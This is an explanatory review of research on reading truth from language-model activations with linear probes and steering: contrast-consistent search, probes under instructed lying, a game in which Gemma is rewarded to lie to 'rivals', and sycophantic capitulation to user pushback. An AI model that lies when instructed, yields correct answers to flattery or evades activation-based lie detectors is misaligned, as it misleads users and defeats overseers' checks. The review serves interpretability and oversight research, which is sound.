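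A misleading cue changes the activations, and adding *d* to an activation changes the total by *w*·*d*. Adding (1, 2) to the Canberra activation changes the total by 2 − 2 = 0, so the score stays the same. Adding (−1, 0) lowers the total by 2, and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.38. If the cue shifted every statement by the same amount, the true ones would still rank above the false ones and the AUROC would stay the same, but a cut-off of 0.5 would now misclassify some statements. If it shifted true and false statements differently, the ranking could also change. For a fair test, the probe should therefore be fitted on one kind of prompt and applied unchanged to the other.

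### Finding a truth direction without labels

A probe that needs labels can only be trained on questions that people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) avoided labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

Burns and colleagues start by answering every question both ways. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", together called a contrast pair. The model reads both texts, and the researchers record an activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the final word and has nothing to do with truth. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average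 "No" activation from each "No" activation.

They then fit a linear probe to the results. If *p₊* is its score for the "Yes" text and *p₋* its score for the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

CCS loss = [*p₊* − (1 − *p₋*)]² + min(*p₊*, *p₋*)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is low when at least one score is close to zero. The table shows why the method needs both.

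| *p₊* | *p₋* | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe needs both losses because it could score 0.5 on everything with the consistency loss alone, or 0 on everything with the confidence loss alone. To answer a question, the probe averages *p₊* and 1 − *p₋*, so if *p₊* is 0.8 and *p₋* is 0.3, "Yes" gets a probability of 0.75.

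Across five models and ten datasets, CCS, which is trained without labels, answered 71.2% of two-choice questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic regression probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

However, the loss is the same for scores of 0.1 and 0.9 as for 0.9 and 0.1, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose without labels.

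CCS may find the wrong property, because truth isn't the only one that belongs to exactly one text in each pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent difference left may not be the knowledge researchers want. Misleading prompts could easily introduce another difference. If every question came with a user's opinion, "the user favours this answer" would be true of one text in each pair and false of the other, so a probe that detected only the user's opinion could reach the same low loss as one that detected the truth.

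### Evidence that truth stays readable

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on a simple kind of misleading prompt. They put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would continue the pattern. Most of their models didn't, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

That result depends on where in the model the activations came from. The robust probe used UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. A probe on the decoder, which writes the answer, fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the model's own answers did. The prefix also may not have misled the model. Burns and colleagues noticed that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar.

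A later replication used much stronger misleading prompts. When the words "What is the incorrect answer?" came before the question, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while the accuracy of a CCS probe fitted on clean prompts fell only from 81% to 80%. On the other models, probe accuracy usually fell when output accuracy did, but by less. The worst case was a prefix that named the wrong answer as one of the choices, which is similar to a user stating a false belief. On DeBERTa, this prefix reduced both output and probe accuracy to below 31%. Guessing would give 50%, so the probes were tending to pick the answer that the prompt mentioned.

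#### Probes on instructed lying

In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), Campbell, Ren and Guo tested a larger chat model, Llama-2-70B, using only easy statements that a smaller version of Llama had judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. They asked the 70B model whether each statement was true, using system prompts to tell it either to answer honestly or to lie. The best honest prompts produced more than 95% correct answers, and the best lying prompts produced less than 5%.

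A model with no information about whether a statement is true would get about half of these questions right, so a model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be using that information. The information must therefore be somewhere in the activations, and Campbell and colleagues looked for it with a separate probe on each attention head. They fitted the probes under one system prompt and tested them under the other.

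In the early and middle layers, a fair number of the probes transferred with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many fell as low as 10%. At 10%, a probe on two-choice questions still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. Campbell and colleagues also compared the coefficients of probes fitted under each prompt, which pointed in similar directions in the earlier layers and in opposite directions later. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate, somewhere around layers 19 to 23.

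A second experiment supports this location. Copying the outputs of the attention heads in those five layers from an honest run into a lying run raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 of the model's roughly 5,000 heads raised it to 83% on the same set of scientific facts, though the effect was weaker on some other topics.

The 90% figure needs some caution because it comes from the best of many probes. Someone who didn't know in advance when the model was lying couldn't use the lying runs to find the heads that transfer well. The pattern across layers is more useful, and it matches what Burns and colleagues saw in UnifiedQA, where the probe further from the output was more robust.

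#### Near-identical accuracy under honest and deceptive prompts

Fu and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer probing of Llama-3.1-8B under one honest prompt and three deceptive ones, such as an instruction to act as an assistant that always lies. The probes were almost equally accurate under all four prompts, and compressing the model to store each weight in four bits instead of 16 barely changed their accuracy. They concluded that the model still "knows" the truth internally when a prompt makes it write falsehoods.

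At each layer, they also divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group. This ratio was generally lower under deceptive prompts, so the two groups were closer together relative to their spread, although a classifier could still separate them.

A probe fitted and tested under the same deceptive prompt can reach high accuracy either by detecting whether a statement is true or by detecting the answer the model is about to give and reversing it. The second method works because a model told to lie should answer "False" to every true statement and "True" to every false one. High accuracy therefore shows that the truth can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't show that a probe fitted on honest prompts would recover it.

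Fu and colleagues also note that they did not test indirect cues, such as telling the model that some people believe a false claim and asking what it thinks. This gap matters for sycophancy because a mistaken user gives the model a reason, however weak, to think the answer is different, whereas an instruction to lie tells it to reverse its answer. The two kinds of prompt could affect the model's activations differently.

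### Evidence that the reading can change

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, largely the same team (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a deceptive instruction changes a model's activations. They gave several models truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 98% to 16%. Other models followed the deceptive instruction less reliably, and a 7B model from Mistral still gave 92% correct answers under it.

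For Llama and Gemma, Long and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable feature. They averaged these lists over all statements for each instruction and compared the averages. The truthful and neutral averages were very similar at every layer (a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction). In Llama, the deceptive average moved sharply away from the truthful one between about layers 10 and 16, and a few features were active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other.

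Long and colleagues describe this as a flip in the model's internal representation of truth. But the averages include both true and false statements, so they would also move if the deceptive instruction shifted every activation by the same amount. In the two-number example, that shift would be a single *d* for all statements, which might leave true and false statements as separate as before. The features that switch on and off could indicate that the model has been told to lie rather than whether a particular statement is true. The reversed probes in Llama-2-70B are better evidence of a flip, because Campbell and colleagues applied the same probes under both prompts.

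Long and colleagues also fitted probes, which predicted the model's answer accurately under all three instructions. They took this as a sign that the model keeps its factual knowledge and changes only the choice of word near the end. The probes can't establish that by themselves, because the label was the answer the model was instructed to give, not the truth, and they fitted a separate probe for each instruction.

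#### A probe in conversation

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on pushback. Tran asked models short factual questions and fitted a probe to predict from each answer's activations whether the answer was correct. He then froze the probe, sent a follow-up message, and scored the model's second answer. Some messages asked for the answer again, some agreed with it, and others said it was wrong and supplied either the right answer or a plausible wrong one.

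If a probe tracked truth, its score would rise only when a wrong answer became right. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose by 0.64 on average when the model corrected a wrong answer after the user supplied the right one, and fell by about 0.35 when a user talked the model out of a correct answer. But it also rose by 0.38 when Tran asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer. He concluded that the probe's score tracks the answer the model keeps.

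Some of that rise may occur because a good probe gives wrong answers low scores at first, so anything that makes it less accurate in the second turn will tend to raise those scores. Fitting the probe on the same questions used to test it exaggerates the effect, because nearly all wrong answers then start close to zero. When Tran refitted the probe without the test questions, the scores of repeated wrong answers still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. The rise did not hold up on four other models, and on two of them the scores fell. The evidence that probes follow persistence therefore comes mainly from one model, with some support from a second.

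The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. The table shows how well four measures ranked Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers above its incorrect ones, scored by AUROC, before and after a user suggested a wrong answer. The probe's figures are for questions that were not in its training data.

| Measure | First answer | After wrong pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.852 | 0.630 |
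| Confidence the model stated in words | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability the model gave to "true" when asked to judge its answer | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The model's judgement of its own answer was as accurate as before, so the information that separates right answers from wrong ones was evidently still available, but the frozen probe no longer detected it well.

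Tran's probe used the last layer, where the earlier studies suggest a probe would have trouble. But he also reports a rise on repeated wrong answers at other layers and tokens, so choosing an earlier layer may not fully fix the problem.

### The labelling trap

A probe can fail under a misleading prompt because of the examples researchers fitted it on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this happens, using a small game. The system prompt tells the model that an access flag is set to 1 or 0. A user then identifies as either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value.

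| User | True value | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. The true value and the prescribed answer are then always the same, so labelling the examples by either one produces exactly the same probe. Testing the probe on more conversations with allies can't show which of the two it detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

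With a rival, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer ranks the true values in reverse. Its AUROCs for the two labels add up to 1, because swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals in every test conversation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on rivals, while a probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations. From the lower score alone, a researcher could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

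A simple formula shows how this can happen. It adapts one that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed for statements with and without the word "not", a case that Jayabahu points out is closely parallel. Suppose the activation is

*h* = *μ* + *τt* + *τra*

where *τ* is 1 if the flag is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and *r* is 1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The vector *t* carries the true value and *a* carries the prescribed answer, since *τr* is positive exactly when the game prescribes "1".

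If *t* = (1, 0) and *a* = (0, 2), then with allies a flag of 1 adds (1, 2) to the activation and a flag of 0 subtracts it, so the difference-of-means probe points along *w* = (1, 2). With this probe, a flag of 1 adds 1 + 4 = 5 to the total for an ally, which is correct. For a rival, a flag of 1 adds (1, −2) to the activation and changes the total by 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe ranks 0 above 1. If the researcher averages over equal numbers of allies and rivals, the prescribed answer cancels out and *w* points along (1, 0). A flag of 1 then adds 1 to the total for both kinds of user.

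If the trace of the prescribed answer were weaker, say *a* = (0, 0.5), the probe fitted on allies would still rank rivals correctly (1 − 0.25 = 0.75). So whether the probe reverses depends on which signal is stronger at the chosen layer. This fits the experiments, where the ally-only probes that reversed at the final layer had read the true value perfectly at earlier layers. Campbell and colleagues saw the same order in Llama-2-70B. A natural explanation is that the planned answer only becomes prominent in the activations after the model has computed it.

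The same problem arises with sycophancy. A researcher who fits a probe only on neutral questions that the model answers correctly can't tell whether the probe detects that Canberra is the capital or that the model is about to answer "Canberra". If a user suggests Sydney and the model gives way, the truth and the model's answer differ. The researcher can therefore add conversations in which the truth, the user's opinion and the model's answer differ, and label them all by the truth. Wei and colleagues applied the same principle to fine-tuning by giving their invented users random opinions.

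#### Refitting can hide or create a change

Fitting a new probe for every prompt in a comparison causes a related problem. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. He fitted one probe on allies under a reference version, froze it, and applied it to the other 14. On rivals, its AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When he refitted the probe on allies for each version, the range was 0.080 to 1.000.

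For one version, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every unseen ally conversation correctly, but on the same rivals the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The model and its activations were identical both times, so a change in AUROC from one prompt to another doesn't by itself mean that the model's representation has changed.

A frozen probe can also do worse than a newly fitted one. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the flag by comparing the lengths of two queues. Frozen probes fitted on both allies and rivals in the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this task, while newly fitted ones reached 1.000.

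#### How far the demonstration goes

The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 overstates the effect of the labels alone. The probe fitted on both groups had about twice as many examples, including labelled examples of the behaviour it had to handle. A developer who has not yet caught a model deceiving anyone may have no labelled examples of that behaviour.

The original game also states the answer in the prompt, so the probe may detect a retained copy of "1" or "0", which it could do by the fourth layer. In the queue version, a probe fitted on a Gemma model instructed to deceive was no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests the model had computed the answer by that point. However, Jayabahu failed to train a model through reward to lie reliably about a value it had to work out.

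Other researchers have reported similarly poor results for probes, including AUROCs of about 0.37 after reinforcement learning and under prompted deception. Jayabahu doesn't claim that his trap caused those results, but his finding means that a truth probe scoring below chance on a lying model doesn't by itself show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

### Is the disagreement only a matter of calibration?

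Everything so far concerns whether a probe gives the right reading. A separate objection is that even a correct reading may not reveal knowledge that the model failed to express. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Is Sting a police officer?" while a probe on its activations favours "no". It is tempting to say that the model knows the answer and is lying. They argue that there are three ways to arrive at such a disagreement:

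- Confabulation: the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is merely unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the output is better on some questions and the probe on others.
- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They keep the word in quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything.

Only the last of these looks like concealed knowledge. To see how common each was, Liu and colleagues compared probes with outputs on three question sets, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate in every case. For GPT-J, their advantage was less than one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions, 4.5 points on science questions, and more than 20 points on a set of factual claims.

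Much of the probes' advantage over the outputs came from calibration, which is how well a stated probability matches the actual rate of success. If a well-calibrated system gives 70% to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them are right. The probes were well calibrated, but the outputs were often overconfident. On two of the three question sets, the probe and the output were rarely both confident in opposite answers. This was common only on the factual claims, where GPT-J's outputs were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, and the probe also made many confident mistakes. Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed that result considerably.

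A weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities, with weights chosen on separate questions, outperformed the probe alone in four of six cases. This suggests that the two draw on partly different information, rather than that the probe reads what the model knows and the output distorts it. The probe was also trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any, which gave the probe an advantage unrelated to honesty.

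#### How far the objection reaches misleading prompts

Liu and colleagues used only neutral prompts, so they couldn't compare a model's responses to neutral and misleading versions of the same question. Their objection still applies where the model was already unsure. Suppose it gives Canberra a probability of 55% when asked neutrally for Australia's capital and 45% when the user mentions Sydney, so that its answer changes from right to wrong. A probe that stays at 55% now disagrees with the output and happens to be correct, but the model was never confident about the capital, so the disagreement is not a case of concealment.

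The objection is much weaker when the model answers confidently and correctly under the neutral prompt. Campbell and colleagues selected easy statements for this reason, and their model's accuracy fell from over 95% to under 5%. Overconfidence can't explain that drop, because a merely uncertain model would score near 50%.

In the replication of Burns and colleagues' experiment, disagreement between the CCS probe and UnifiedQA's output was much more informative when the prompt asked for falsehoods. On clean prompts, the two disagreed on 24% of questions, and the probe was right in 51% of those cases, about what chance would give, as Liu and colleagues would predict. When the prompt asked the same model for the incorrect answer, they disagreed on 70% of questions, and the probe was right in 86% of those cases.

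A mistaken user is a harder case for a probe than an order to lie. In Tran's experiment, the probe's calibration got worse under wrong pushback. The average gap between its scores and the actual rate of correct answers grew from 0.12 to 0.26, so the probe can't be assumed to be better calibrated than other methods there. It was also only slightly better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.649 against 0.630 for the probability the model assigned to the answer's words. On Qwen2.5-7B, asking the model whether its answer was true gave a much better warning that the user had talked it into a mistake.

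## How can a probe's reading change the answer?

When a probe gives "Sydney" a low score, a program can look for another answer that the probe scores higher, such as "Canberra". It can also flag the answer, withhold it, or ask the model again. Steering changes the model's output more directly, by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. A developer can also use the score as a penalty in training, so that the next version of the model is less likely to write "Sydney".

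### Choosing the answer the probe scores highest

Suppose a program asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times under the misleading prompt, and the model writes "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times. A majority vote would return "Sydney". If the probe scores the "Canberra" replies higher, the program can return "Canberra" instead.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested this kind of selection on ordinary questions, and it improved accuracy on every task examined. The gain was notable on questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer across repeated attempts. The method can't help if the model writes "Sydney" all ten times, unless the program gets candidates elsewhere. It also needs a probe that still ranks answers well after the user has spoken, and Tran's frozen probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing then.

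The model's own probabilities may work nearly as well as a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50%. Yet a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument it had not been fitted on.

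That looks like knowledge the model is failing to express, but most of it was already in the output. The model picks the word with the highest score, so here it answers "YES" whenever

*m* = score for "YES" − score for "NO"

is above zero. Villuri and colleagues found that *m* was usually higher for valid conclusions (an AUROC of 0.89), but it was above zero for all of them. If valid conclusions averaged 6 and invalid ones 4, say, the model would always answer "YES", although a cut-off of 5 would separate most of them. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt (82%). In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's AUROC was less than 0.01 higher than that of *m*.

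Sometimes neither method can recover the correct answer because the model doesn't know it. In the same study, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 and that of *m* was 0.54 on questions about the final position of an ant after a long series of moves.

None of these prompts contained a user's opinion, and the model was biased towards one particular word. A user's suggestion pushes the model towards whichever answer the user names, so no single cut-off would correct for both a user who suggests Sydney and one who suggests Melbourne. A program would have to work out which answer the user had named and lower that answer's score. This would restore the neutral answer only if suggestions raised scores by a fairly steady amount, which Villuri and colleagues didn't test.

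### Flagging, abstaining and asking again

A probe can flag "Sydney" as probably wrong without identifying "Canberra" as the right answer. In his thesis, *Truthfulness in Large Language Models* (2023), Kevin Liu, who also worked on *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that a probe on the last layer improved accuracy by reducing the model's confidence in wrong answers, but was less effective at moving it towards right ones.

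If the score falls below a cut-off such as 0.3, a program could show the answer with a caution, reply that the answer is uncertain, or pass the question to a person. The user who suggested Sydney would no longer get a confident false answer, but might not learn the capital either. A higher cut-off flags more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

A probe is worth adding only if it detects wrong answers better than the model's output does, and that depends on why the answer is wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with output-based methods on TruthfulQA, where models often state popular misconceptions with confidence. Output-based methods, such as asking the model whether its answer was true, had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64, while probes trained with labels reached 0.80 to 0.94. On more ordinary questions, the two approaches performed about equally well. For Qwen2-7B, asking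 the model gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets, and a simple classifier on its activations gave 0.91 to 0.97.

A user's pushback seems closer to the second case. After a user had persuaded the model in Tran's experiment to give up a correct answer, the model could still judge its own answer well, and much better than the probe did. We can't expect the same of a model that has learned a misconception from its training data.

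#### How to ask again

The safest way to ask again is without the cue. The program deletes a sentence such as "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", sends the neutral question, and uses the new answer or compares it with the old one. Removing the cue is harder when it is a false premise, because the program has to rewrite the question rather than delete a sentence.

Replying "Are you sure?" is easier but can do more harm than good. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions using four kinds of pushback, none of which supplied the right answer. Qwen replaced 41.8% of its correct answers with wrong ones and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong answers. For Llama, the figures were 43.1% and 14.0%.

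In the Qwen figures, a challenge corrects 12.5% of wrong answers but spoils 41.8% of correct ones. Challenging every flagged answer therefore gains more correct answers than it loses only if more than about 77% of the flagged answers are wrong. The effect of the challenge's wording also differs by model. Qwen changed its answer most often after a plain "Are you sure?", and Llama after a user said the answer was upsetting.

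These models are very small. A larger model that can reason before it replies may make better use of a second chance, but a neutrally worded question from the program is still less likely to mislead it.

### Steering the model

Steering changes the activation *h* by a fixed amount:

*h*(steered) = *h* + *ασ* · *w* ÷ ‖*w*‖

Here *w* is the direction, and dividing it by its length ‖*w*‖ scales it to length one. The number *σ* is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and *α* sets the strength. The sign of *α* is positive if *w* points towards truth and negative if it points towards sycophancy.

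The two-number probe from the previous section had *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −3.5. A misleading cue moved the Canberra activation from (3, 1) to (2, 1), which lowered its score to 0.38. The length of *w* is √5, or about 2.24, so with *ασ* = 1, steering adds (0.89, −0.45). The activation becomes (2.89, 0.55) and the score rises to 0.85.

Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations raises the probe's score for any statement, true or false. For example, it raises the score for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from 0.03 to 0.22. This increase follows from how the score is calculated and doesn't show that the model will write "Canberra". Steering can produce that answer only if the later layers use the direction in computing the next word.

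#### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs every time the model produced a token.

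The best direction was the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. It raised LLaMA-7B's score on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's own coefficients, *w*, and 31.2% for a random direction. Choosing the heads still required the probes.

The paper's well-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The abstract reports that its truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, but those figures are a combined score, which multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

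The combined score is needed because a model can avoid every falsehood by saying "I have no comment". Stronger steering produced more of these replies, and beyond a certain strength the combined score fell. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share gives the share of informative answers. For Alpaca, this fell only from about 99% to 98%. For Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, it fell from about 93% to 84%, while the truthful share rose from 55.6% to 88.6%.

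Li and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same 5% of the questions. Fine-tuning and steering produced similar shares of truthful answers (47.1% and 49.1%), but more of the truthful answers were informative with steering, which had the higher combined score (43.5% against 36.1%). Putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave a higher combined score than either method, at 49.5%.

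The added vector is always the same, so a developer can store it in the model's weights, where it adds almost no computation. Steering then changes the weights, as fine-tuning does, but the change is found by fitting probes rather than by training the model on its outputs.

In TruthfulQA, no user argues for the wrong answer. The 2026 results are mixed on whether steering also helps when a user does.

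#### Steering against pushback

Genadi and colleagues compared steering at several places in the model. Each layer has attention heads and a block called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Probes for sycophancy were accurate in all three and reached 99.6% in Gemma-3-4B's residual stream. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer after a user expressed doubt.

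| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe directions, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering clearly worked only when applied to a small set of attention heads. In Llama, steering the MLP or the residual stream seemed to help, but slightly less than steering them in random directions did. Steering several MLP layers at once sometimes made the model write nonsense.

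The successful heads were mostly in the middle layers and drew heavily on the user's expression of doubt and the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues think this is why steering them works, because it interferes with how the doubt influences the next answer.

Their figures also give some idea of whether steering over-corrects. After the user expressed doubt, Gemma corrected about 24% of its wrong first answers without steering and about 39% with it. Llama's rate went from about 25% to 22% with steering. These rates are inferred from rounded percentages, but they don't suggest that steering made either model stubborn, the way pinpoint tuning seems to have made Llama-2-13B.

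Genadi and colleagues then tried the truth direction that Li and colleagues had used. Steering Gemma along it made both its first and second answers more accurate, but the model gave up correct answers as often as before. The truth and sycophancy directions were only weakly related (average cosine similarity of −0.22). A developer who wants the model to keep saying Canberra when a user objects may therefore need a probe trained on examples of the model giving in, not just on true and false statements.

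#### A direction that wasn't there

Such a probe may not be easy to find. Aamir and Bin Adil read the residual stream of their two small models just before the second answer began, looking for a direction that separated conversations where the model was about to give way from those where it would hold firm.

In a pilot with 52 conversations, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations used to find it and 0.53 on questions left out of the fitting. With 1,536 numbers in each activation and so few examples, some direction was bound to fit. In the full experiment, the best results on unseen questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. Qwen's result was barely better than the method achieved with shuffled labels, and Llama's was no better. Aamir and Bin Adil had set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction, so they did not steer either model.

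The method could find a direction when there was one, since it detected whether the conversation contained any pushback with an AUROC of 1.000. The models clearly represented the user's objection, but the method could not read in the same way whether they would give in.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 99.6% that Genadi and colleagues report for a somewhat larger model. One possible reason is that the labelled conversations in their dataset include the second answer, which often opens with an apology. Recognising that a model has given in is easier than predicting that it will. Aamir and Bin Adil's result is also limited to one position in two small models, and they did not test attention heads.

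#### Borrowing a sceptic

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, took their steering vectors from a public library of roles. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activation when it plays a role, such as a sceptic, and when it responds as usual. They compared these vectors, which were not built to target sycophancy, with one that was, made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

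They added each vector to one middle layer and measured how strongly the model favoured the option that matched the user's opinion. The borrowed vectors, averaged over three roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate), had 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. Gemma's baseline share of sycophantic choices was 59.7%. The Skeptic vector reduced it by 9.6 percentage points and the targeted vector by 8.9.

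The Qwen result is weaker than it looks because random vectors of the same size also reduced the model's sycophancy, by widely varying amounts. The three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better than the random average, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. On Gemma, random vectors did very little, so the choice of direction mattered more.

The test used questions from a survey of philosophers, which have no agreed answer, so it can't show that a steered model would go back to answering "Canberra". Kelkar and colleagues also tested Qwen on 16 true and false factual claims, and it got them all right both without steering and when steered with Skeptic or Judge. This is some evidence against over-correction, but it doesn't show that the vectors can fix mistakes, because the unsteered model made none.

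These vectors acted on the residual stream, where Genadi and colleagues had little success. But the models were much larger, the questions were about opinions, and the directions came from averages rather than probes, so the two results don't directly conflict.

#### How hard to steer

Stronger steering doesn't always increase the intended effect. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tested a single added vector on three models and three datasets. The average rank correlation between strength and effect was −0.12, where 1 would mean that every increase in strength moved behaviour further in the intended direction. On Gemma, the share of honest answers rose at moderate strength, fell sharply at higher strength and then partly recovered.

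Their alternative multiplies parts of the activation instead of adding to it. They compare activations for sycophantic and honest answers, find the 100 or 150 directions along which the differences vary most, and split each new activation into the part that lies along those directions and the rest:

*h*(steered) = *μ* + *β*² · (part along those directions) + *β* · (the rest)

Here *μ* is a fixed average, and *β* = 1 leaves the activation unchanged. The method raised the rank correlation to 0.92. Its largest reduction in sycophancy was, on average, only slightly better than a single vector's (15.4% against 13.2%), so the main gain was predictability. Predictability matters because a developer who sets the strength too high risks a model that disputes whatever the user says.

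### Why a readable property may not drive the answer

A probe can use any pattern in the activations that correlates with truth, whether or not the model uses it to choose its words. At the last layer, the model scores "Canberra" higher than "Sydney" when *u*·*h* is above zero, where *h* is the activation vector and *u* is the scoring coefficients for "Canberra" minus those for "Sydney". Adding a steering vector *v* to *h* changes *u*·*h* by *u*·*v*.

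Suppose that both numbers in a two-number activation are higher for true answers, but the second separates true from false more cleanly. A probe might then learn *w* = (1, 3). If the model uses only the first number, *u* = (1, 0). Adding a unit vector along *w*, about (0.32, 0.95), raises the probe's score by 3.16 but the model's preference for Canberra by only 0.32. If the probe had relied on the second number alone, steering would raise its score without changing the answer.

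Earlier layers have no such simple formula, because later layers can transform the activation. Researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. They took a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98 and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features.

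Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a tiny change in each would alter the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. They then removed different parts of the activation and counted how many answers flipped.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
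|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe had a large effect on the probe's reading and a smaller one on the answer. With a larger set of 54 shared features, up to 27% of answers flipped. The gap between shared features and those that only the probe relied on narrowed in a stricter test, where the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. In that test, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

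Removing the probe's entire direction flipped more answers than removing any of the 16-feature sets, so the direction did matter to the model's answers. However, the features that weigh most in the probe do not necessarily weigh most in the answer. The study tested one model, one layer and an instruction to lie, so the proportions could be quite different when a user is merely mistaken.

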